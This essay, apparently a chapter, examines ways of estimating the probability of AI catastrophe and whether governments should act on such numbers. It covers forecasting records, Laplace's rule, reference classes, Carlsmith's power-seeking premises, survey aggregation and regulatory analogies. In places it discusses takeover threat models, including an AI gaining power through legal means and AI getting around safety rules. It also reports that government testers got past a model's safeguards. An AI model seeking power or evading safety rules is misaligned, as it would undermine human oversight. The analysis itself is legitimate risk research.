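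| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so adding forecasters helps only if they are good. Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own benchmark in July. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest open to both.

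AI forecasters could make the test in the last row of the earlier table practical. Researchers could give several systems the same few thousand questions about unlikely events, such as a particular bank failing within a month, and see which ones overestimate the probabilities. They could also ask the most accurate systems about AI catastrophe. But the answers might partly repeat published estimates, as the language models' answers to AI Impacts' question may have done.

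The remaining problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise first, is that a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind, however many questions the forecaster answers. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record is no reason to believe her, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens. Similarly, a forecaster who has learned how often banks fail has shown that she can handle small probabilities where past cases exist, but there are no past cases of losing control of a system more capable than its makers. Restricting the test to AI questions wouldn't help much either, because so many of the answers would depend on the same few developments.

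Accuracy could fall gradually as questions become less familiar, or it could collapse at some point. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander calls finding out which of these happens the main thing left to learn, now that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Researchers could start with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They can also compare one-year questions with five-year questions, or common events with rare ones. In the million-question analysis, forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which suggests that a question's importance may also affect accuracy. Each comparison needs events whose outcomes are known, so extending the results to an AI catastrophe would still require judging how similar it is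 to the events that forecasters have been right about.

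## Estimates built from past cases and from chains of argument

A forecaster without a relevant track record can still show how she reached her number, either by counting how often similar things have happened or by splitting the claim into steps and estimating each one. Whether this gives the number a better basis than intuition depends on the inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on the probability of global disasters and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

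### Counting years without a catastrophe

The simplest calculation uses only the fact that an event has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for this, called the rule of succession. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The same rule gives a probability of 11/12 for another head after ten heads in a row from a coin of unknown bias.

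The rule starts by treating every possible chance p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that it happens next time is

∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Researchers have worked on AI for about 80 years without causing an existential catastrophe, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 82 for one in the next year. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without going extinct, which gives 1 in 300,002. After n years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for one in the next m years. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, that is 48% if we count years of AI research and 0.025% if we count years of human history.

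The arithmetic is right in both cases, but neither set of years is a good comparison. Nearly all of human history passed without any AI, and the 80 years of research involved systems much weaker than the ones people worry about. The 48% also comes largely from the starting assumption, which is the principle of indifference again. With no experience, n is 0 and the rule gives 1 in 2, so it would have given even odds of catastrophe in the first year of AI research. Eighty years without a catastrophe are too few to outweigh that assumption.

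The longer record is also weak evidence because anyone alive to count the years will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk of extinction was high or low. Beard and colleagues suggest that near misses can help. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records will probably contain no strike, but it may contain several close passes. For AI, people would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

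### Choosing comparable cases

Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for closer comparisons by collecting groups of events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might plausibly belong. He then estimated how often the events in each group had ended in extinction or something like it. His probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the groups. His estimates for a fifty-year period were as follows.

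| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a far more capable species arrives | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

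He gave the estimates equal weight by default, reduced the weight of those that largely repeated one another, and made exceptions where he thought a comparison was especially good or poor. He gave the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, because many arguments about AI already rely on that comparison, and the next most to the known extinction threats. The weighted average across all the classes was about 4%. The weighted geometric mean of the odds was 0.03%, so the choice of pooling rule alone changed the result more than a hundredfold.

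The species estimates vary widely with the group of animals used for comparison. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the right comparison for AI, the starting figure is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape is therefore 50%/8, or 6.25%. For the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. Choosing among these figures means deciding whether advanced AI would resemble humans in particular or clever animals in general, which is much of what people already disagreed about.

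Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. I think the second is the main benefit of the exercise. Most of his classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%, so a person who gives 90% needs a further argument.

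No earlier invention has caused human extinction, so an estimate based on past inventions again depends on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that gives 0.5/(n + 1) for an event that has not happened in n trials. After seven inventions without an extinction, it gives 6.25%, while Laplace's rule gives 11%. He also calculated the highest true rate at which a record with no extinctions would still have at least a 1% chance of occurring. When he grouped inventions into broad categories, that rate was 48.7%, so the record rules out only very high rates.

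Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI would control. His averages were between 16% and 26%, much higher than his averages for extinction. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates can also come from arguments. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each a probability.

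| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
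| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For instance, the 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that humanity loses power given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore correct even though the premises are closely connected.

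Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can double the original estimate. Raising the third premise from 40% to 55% and the fifth from 40% to 60% brings the product to 10.6%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The estimate also covers only one kind of disaster. It leaves out people deliberately using AI to kill, for example, so someone who accepts all six numbers should have an overall p(doom) above 5%.

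The list helps because people can look for evidence on each part separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a similar list of claims. One claim is that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use, and researchers can test this long before 2070.

### Whether adding steps lowers the answer

A common objection is that splitting an event into many stages lowers the final probability. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, and ten give 0.6%, so someone who wants a low number can add more steps. People also hesitate to write 98% even when a step is that likely, and they may forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened.

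Carlsmith replied by restating the argument with only three premises, and again got about 5%. The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but he chose both sets of numbers and already knew the first result when he chose the second set.

Better evidence comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes under the name Froolow. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed advanced AI would exist. Multiplying their average answers to the six steps gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe, while their direct estimates averaged 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The step-by-step figures were about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct ones, as the objection predicts. Averaging each step across people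 before multiplying may have hidden larger gaps in individuals' answers.

Multiplying steps can also raise the estimated chance of catastrophe, if survival depends on every step. Suppose a good outcome requires solving six problems in time, each with a 60% chance of being solved. The probability of survival is then 4.7%, and that of catastrophe 95%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, cites Nate Soares as an example of this view. He thinks many groups could each cause a disaster and that a long list of things must go right to prevent one. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without completing any such list.

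A careful person could estimate one probability from a list of the conditions necessary for catastrophe and another from a list of those necessary for survival. If she gets 5% for catastrophe and 5% for survival, at least one list is wrong, perhaps because it includes a condition that isn't necessary.

### The mean or a typical value

Froolow mainly argued that uncertainty about each step makes low-risk futures more likely than people realise. For each of the six steps, he picked one respondent's answer at random. He then multiplied the answers together, and repeated this process 5,000 times. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were at least 50%. He summarised them by the geometric mean of their odds, which was 1.6%.

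A two-step example shows why the typical forecast is so low. Suppose a person thinks the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and that the two steps are unrelated. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if she had used 50% for each step. A very low probability at one step keeps the product low whatever the probability at the other, because no probability is higher than 100%.

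She should use the mean as her own credence, just as averaging is correct when one of several experts is right and nobody knows which. If she sold bets that both steps would happen, priced at the median of 9%, she would expect to lose money. The same reasoning applies to Froolow's 5,000 forecasts, whose mean is 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

Froolow borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has detected alien civilisations. The typical number of civilisations matters there, because we can't tell from the mean how likely it is that we are alone. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe contained 10 billion other civilisations or none, the mean would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. In Froolow's case, each of the 5,000 numbers is already a probability of catastrophe, so their mean is the overall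 probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this point with Carlsmith's numbers. Adding a lot of uncertainty to each step cut the median from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean.

Froolow made each of the 5,000 opinions by mixing several people's answers, so nobody held them. This counts against defending the 1.6% on the grounds that some people recommend the geometric mean of odds for pooling the opinions of different experts.

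The mixing causes a further problem that using the mean doesn't solve. Suppose one person gives 20% to each of six steps and another gives 90% to each. Their own products are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If we draw each step at random from either person, the mean is only 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. In general, for two quantities x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x)(mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive when people who give high answers to one step also give high answers to the other. Mixing answers from different respondents removes the covariance. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, both summaries rose.

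| Treatment of the survey answers | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Froolow thought the difference too small to undermine his approach, but it nearly doubles the mean risk. His claim that the spread matters is stronger. If some plausible estimates of the risk are below 3% and others are above 50%, research that could show which are more accurate may be worth a lot of money.

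### Causal models

Carlsmith's argument is a single chain, but a disaster could happen in several ways. Engineers represent this with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If two causes must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either is enough, and the causes are independent, the probability of failure is one minus the chance that neither occurs. Two independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined fault trees with influence diagrams, in which arrows show how one event or decision affects another.

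The MTAIR project built an interactive model of about 150 parts based on Carlsmith's argument. Users enter their own probabilities for each step, or choose those of the reviewers the funder Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15%. A separate part of the model covers broader considerations, such as how often people have been wrong about extinction or the effects of new technology. It also includes a reminder that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them.

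Users then decide how much weight to give each part. Suppose the steps give 9% and the broader considerations give 1%. If the steps count three times as much, the weighted average is 7%, and with equal weights it is 5%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, but no data can settle which weights are right.

Some workshop participants imagined an AI system that gains power by entirely legal means, as people hand it more and more control. Such a system might gain power without first doing the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, so the chain would leave it out. The model also treats uncertainty about each of the six steps as unrelated to uncertainty about the others, although its builders doubt that this is true.

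### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every calculation of this kind gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1%. The case where the model is right adds about 0.000000001 to the overall risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

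The chance of a serious mistake may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. American scientists expected a 1954 nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked one of the reactions.

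Their main example is the risk that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance of one such disaster, at a collider in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, which observers would find in any case. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, but it needed further assumptions that could also be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which are so small that almost any doubt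 about the reasoning would outweigh them.

The correction changes middling probabilities only a little, and can raise or lower them. Suppose Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being flawed. His 5% estimate becomes 4.2% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 6% if that risk is 10%. The correction always moves extreme probabilities towards the middle. If someone's argument gives a 99.99% chance of doom, but they see a 5% chance that it is flawed and put the risk at 20% in that case, their estimate should be 96%.

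The correction applies to the probability an argument produces, so a person whose credence already allows for her own mistakes shouldn't apply it again. The correction also requires a probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which the argument can't supply. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that one may hold if another fails. A safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, gave three separate reasons for thinking them harmless.

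### What each method can show

Beard and colleagues assessed methods for estimating the probability of global disasters. They rated each method from very low to high on how rigorously it uses evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily small research groups can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
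| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These judgements are informal, but they fit the attempts to estimate AI risk fairly well. Laplace's rule and most of the reference classes are extrapolations, which Beard and colleagues think can at least give a starting point for updating. Carlsmith's estimate combines a simple model with one person's opinions. A Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event under every combination of its direct causes, could represent the connections that Froolow's method ignored. But someone would have to supply all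 those probabilities, and for AI most would also be opinions.

Researchers who use the same model can still reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who estimated the chance that laboratory work on modified flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would escape control, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

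A shared model can still show where people disagree. In Froolow's survey, the self-described experts and the full group gave similar answers for most steps. They differed most on whether AI systems with the power to cause great damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The experts put the probability at 75.9%, and the full group put it at 57.0%. If the experts had also said 57.0%, their overall figure would have fallen from 29.6% to 22.2%, closing about two thirds of the gap with the full group.

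## Whether governments should act on these numbers

Two forecasters can use a shared model to find where they disagree, but a government may have to decide before either changes her mind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these numbers in their decisions. Unlike von Mises, they largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind researchers or companies forecasting an AI catastrophe. But they think a government that forces people to do things owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's guess can't provide one.

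### Justifying a policy to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to point to past cases, as an insurer does. An insurer's estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is close enough to set a premium. When forecasters considered Greece's chances of leaving the euro in 2015, no country had ever left, so they had to choose between failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency as comparisons. Extinction from AI is even less like any recorded event. Narayanan and Kapoor say that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

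A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

That leaves personal judgement backed by a good forecasting record. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and no forecaster has a record on events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting records can't be used to identify people who exaggerate rare dangers, although their calculation greatly overstates how many questions it would take to do so.

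Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high, because of who chooses to enter the field and because a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment in the safety community. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for a debate about coercion, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high.

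Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies that rely on such models would bear a definite cost now to prevent a danger they may not believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification for milder measures, such as preparing for job losses, and accept governments' use of forecasts of AI's economic effects.

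The principle is hard to apply because reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe. If a company releases a dangerous system, the people it endangers haven't agreed to that either. Favouring the company means believing that it is worse for a state to restrict people wrongly than to fail to protect them. Many people believe this, but it is a view about the role of the state, and evidence about forecasts can't establish it.

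### A defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments should choose policies suited to a range of possible risks. Hickman asks how much the restrictions would increase the risk, and what range the policies should suit. Different readers also interpret words such as "negligible" very differently.

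Her example of a useful number comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus users began forecasting whether Russia would invade before 2023. Their combined probability was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, commentators in Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera were writing that Russia probably or certainly wouldn't attack. A minister could have learned a lot from that rise, though the question was a familiar type and the answer came within weeks.

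Hickman also thinks numbers help people see why they disagree. She imagines a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the US power grid for a day. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives the attack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Another puts the risk at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would raise the risk estimate only to 10.2%, because he already expects something like it.

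The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the total risk she gave. Hickman didn't intend the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her more.

Her argument about accountability is weaker. She suggests trusting people less about AI if its progress keeps surprising them, but in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to views on long-term risk. Numbers don't always make people's views clear either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that term for people whose p(doom) is about a thousand times lower.

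### When the disagreement changes the decision

Whether a dispute about probabilities matters to a government depends on what it is deciding. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L. It pays, on average, if the probability of the loss is higher than

p = C/(r × L).

If the precaution costs 1, halves the risk, and the loss would be 100, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%.

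| Probability of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| 3% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 5 | +4 |
| 30% | 15 | +14 |

A 3% chance of extinction, the AI experts' median, would justify the precaution, but the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would not. Estimates of 10% and 30% are much further apart in percentage points, but either would justify the precaution, so the government doesn't need to know which is right.

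The threshold depends on the other numbers. If the loss would be 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and both medians are high enough to justify the precaution. If the loss is 100 but the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%, and both medians are too low. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about the policy. Someone who thinks, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely should oppose restrictions whatever the probability of catastrophe.

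Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss, which puts the threshold close to zero and makes almost any precaution that works at all seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They warn that even without counting future people, a 1% risk of a global catastrophe could seem to justify stopping AI development. But that depends on how much would be lost by stopping it. If a halt caused a loss of 10 and removed nine tenths of the risk of a loss of 100, it would be better than doing nothing only if that risk was above about 11%.

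A commenter on the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. In the example, a government that rejects the precaution because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 2%, and it has no better evidence for that than others have for a risk of 3%.

Another reader pointed out that a probability is useful for this calculation only if it describes what would happen without the precaution. If a forecaster says 3% because she expects governments to adopt a precaution that halves the risk, her estimate without it would be 6%. The precaution therefore lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, not the 1.5 that halving her stated figure would suggest. This mistake is easy to make with real forecasts, such as those of the worried participants in the 2023 project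 who became less worried once politicians took notice. If a government relaxed because of those lower estimates, it would remove the political attention that had lowered them.

### Confidence as well as probability

Before American forces raided bin Laden's compound, officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that such a range can always be condensed into one number. A government that thought 0.38% and 3% equally likely to be right would use their average, 1.69%, and narrowly reject the precaution in the example above.

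A single probability doesn't show how well supported it is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) defines an analyst's confidence as how sound she thinks the basis for her probability is, and divides it into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, which depends on how far her judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. For example, a doctor's judgement that a patient probably doesn't have a disease rests on more reliable evidence if a series of tests found no sign of it than if the doctor knows only that the disease is rare. The second part is the range of reasonable opinion, meaning the probabilities that informed people could defend. The third is responsiveness, meaning how much further study might change the estimate.

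In standard decision theory, a 3% probability based on a hunch calls for the same action as one based on extensive data. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability still matters when a policy harms people, just as a jury shouldn't convict on suspicion alone, however strong. In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts of such a programme, so he gave the judgement low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat.

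Narayanan and Kapoor cite the paper and make a similar political argument. They say that forecasts of AI catastrophe are unreliable and that opinions vary widely. If so, a government has reason to hesitate before banning something, but less reason before funding safety research, which coerces people far less.

Ministers seem able to use this extra information. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey experiments, each part of confidence separately influenced how national security officials judged high-stakes decisions. Members of the public could also tell the three parts apart when they made political forecasts. Lohn's two extra questions for experts, about the strength of the evidence on each side, would help with the first part.

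Whether it is worth waiting depends on how far new evidence could move the estimate. Suppose the government that is torn between 0.38% and 3% could commission a study that would show which is right. It would do nothing without the study. The study gives it a 50% chance of learning that the risk is 3% and gaining 0.5 from the precaution, so the study is worth up to 0.25, a quarter of what the precaution costs. A study that couldn't move the estimate past 2% would be worth nothing for this decision. Even the best questions in the 2023 project were expected to narrow the gap only slightly, so a government that waits for the two sides to agree may wait a long time.

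Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to start with laws that require AI companies to disclose more, then use what they learn to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he estimates powerful AI is one or two years away, which leaves little time for a second round of laws. The disclosures may well be informative, but they can only shape those rules if they arrive while governments still have time to act.

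### Policies for a wide range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the example below, a government chooses one of four policies. The figures are invented, and the loss is again 100. "Resilience" stands for measures such as better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, which prevent enough ordinary harm to cover their cost. The last four columns give each policy's net cost plus the remaining expected loss.

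| Policy | Net cost | Risk removed | If risk is 0.38% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Resilience | 0 | 10% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9 | 27 |
| The earlier precaution | 1 | 50% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Halt AI development | 10 | 90% | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11 | 13 |

If the risk is between 0.38% and 3%, resilience is a safe choice, because it is the best policy at the lower end and only 0.2 worse than the best at the upper end. But if the risk could be as high as 30%, resilience could be 14 worse than a halt. The precaution is then the safest compromise, since it is never more than 3 worse than the best policy. Widening the range has therefore raised the smallest worst-case shortfall among the four policies from 0.2 to 3. Resilience is the only one of the three active policies that helps if the risk is negligible, so Narayanan and Kapoor's test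 would select it even when the plausible range reaches 30%. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked that policies also do well if the risk is high.

Their more recent work focuses on resilience. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. They want many defences against AI risks, and call resilience the most neglected. They sum up their position in four theses, none of which relies on a probability of catastrophe.

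But a government that relies mainly on resilience still assumes that society will have time to adapt. That assumption could fail if AI began to improve itself quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for this regularly to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such open-ended work and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which would include this year's mathematical proofs. If later tests pointed to rapid self-improvement, a government could move from resilience to a stricter policy, provided it had prepared one in advance.

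The research organisation RAND gives the United States similar advice. According to Clark, in *Import AI 473*, a RAND paper argues that the country should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will unfold. This too costs money, some of it for options that will never be used.

### Reactors and airliners

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have faced a similar shortage of evidence. For about twenty years, the US government licensed nuclear power reactors without estimating the probability of a serious accident. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that there was too little operating experience to calculate this probability. Regulators instead imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required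 several layers of protection. The first full estimate of accident risks came in 1975, and the Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986.

The NRC now uses both probabilities and fixed tests. Its guidelines are 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate. If a plant is above these levels, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same. Every plant must also pass the fixed tests, whatever the probabilities. For example, its designers must show that the emergency cooling would work if a major pipe broke and the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.

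Aviation guidance also combines a numerical limit with a rule that applies regardless of probability. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. According to the guidance, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain.

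The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 per year. That is five times the guideline for a large early release at one reactor, and extinction is a far worse event. If we take the estimate at face value, AI would fail any standard of this kind, even on this more optimistic median. But a reactor's risk estimate comes from a model of that particular plant, with failure rates for its parts that engineers can often check. Nobody can break down the 0.38% this way, so a regulator can't use it to decide which design to reject.

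### What AI regulators lack

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries and finds that all of them mix probabilities with fixed requirements. It recommends the same for AI but gives several reasons why this is difficult. AI models are produced by training rather than designed part by part, and their developers can't fully explain how they work. A model has so many uses that nobody can list all the accidents it must withstand. Unlike industrial equipment, it may also find ways around a safety rule. Finally, nobody can test a loss of control by letting one happen.

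In one arrangement they describe, developers would estimate the risks of each system, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The estimates would cover much narrower events than the end of humanity. In one method, researchers show cybersecurity experts a task that a model can do, then ask how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. For the worst harms, Touzet and colleagues say the probability must be zero and call for systems that developers can prove safe. But no industry achieves zero, and even the aviation rule against single failures leaves the possibility of two unlikely failures on the same flight.

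Governments can set fixed requirements without first estimating probabilities. The US Navy certifies that its submarines are watertight using only evidence that inspectors can verify, and excludes probabilistic estimates because inspectors can't verify them. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its usual analysis because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could likewise require security measures or tests before release without settling whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. It would still need some idea of the danger to decide how strict the requirements should be.

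Official bodies have so far moved towards analysing risks in this piecemeal way. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model the systemic risks of their systems. Britain's 2025 National Risk Register places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid with broad bands for likelihood and impact. Neither document requires anyone to accept a p(doom) from a survey.

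Requirements also depend on someone being able to check them. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version, which left the public with only OpenAI's claim to rely on.
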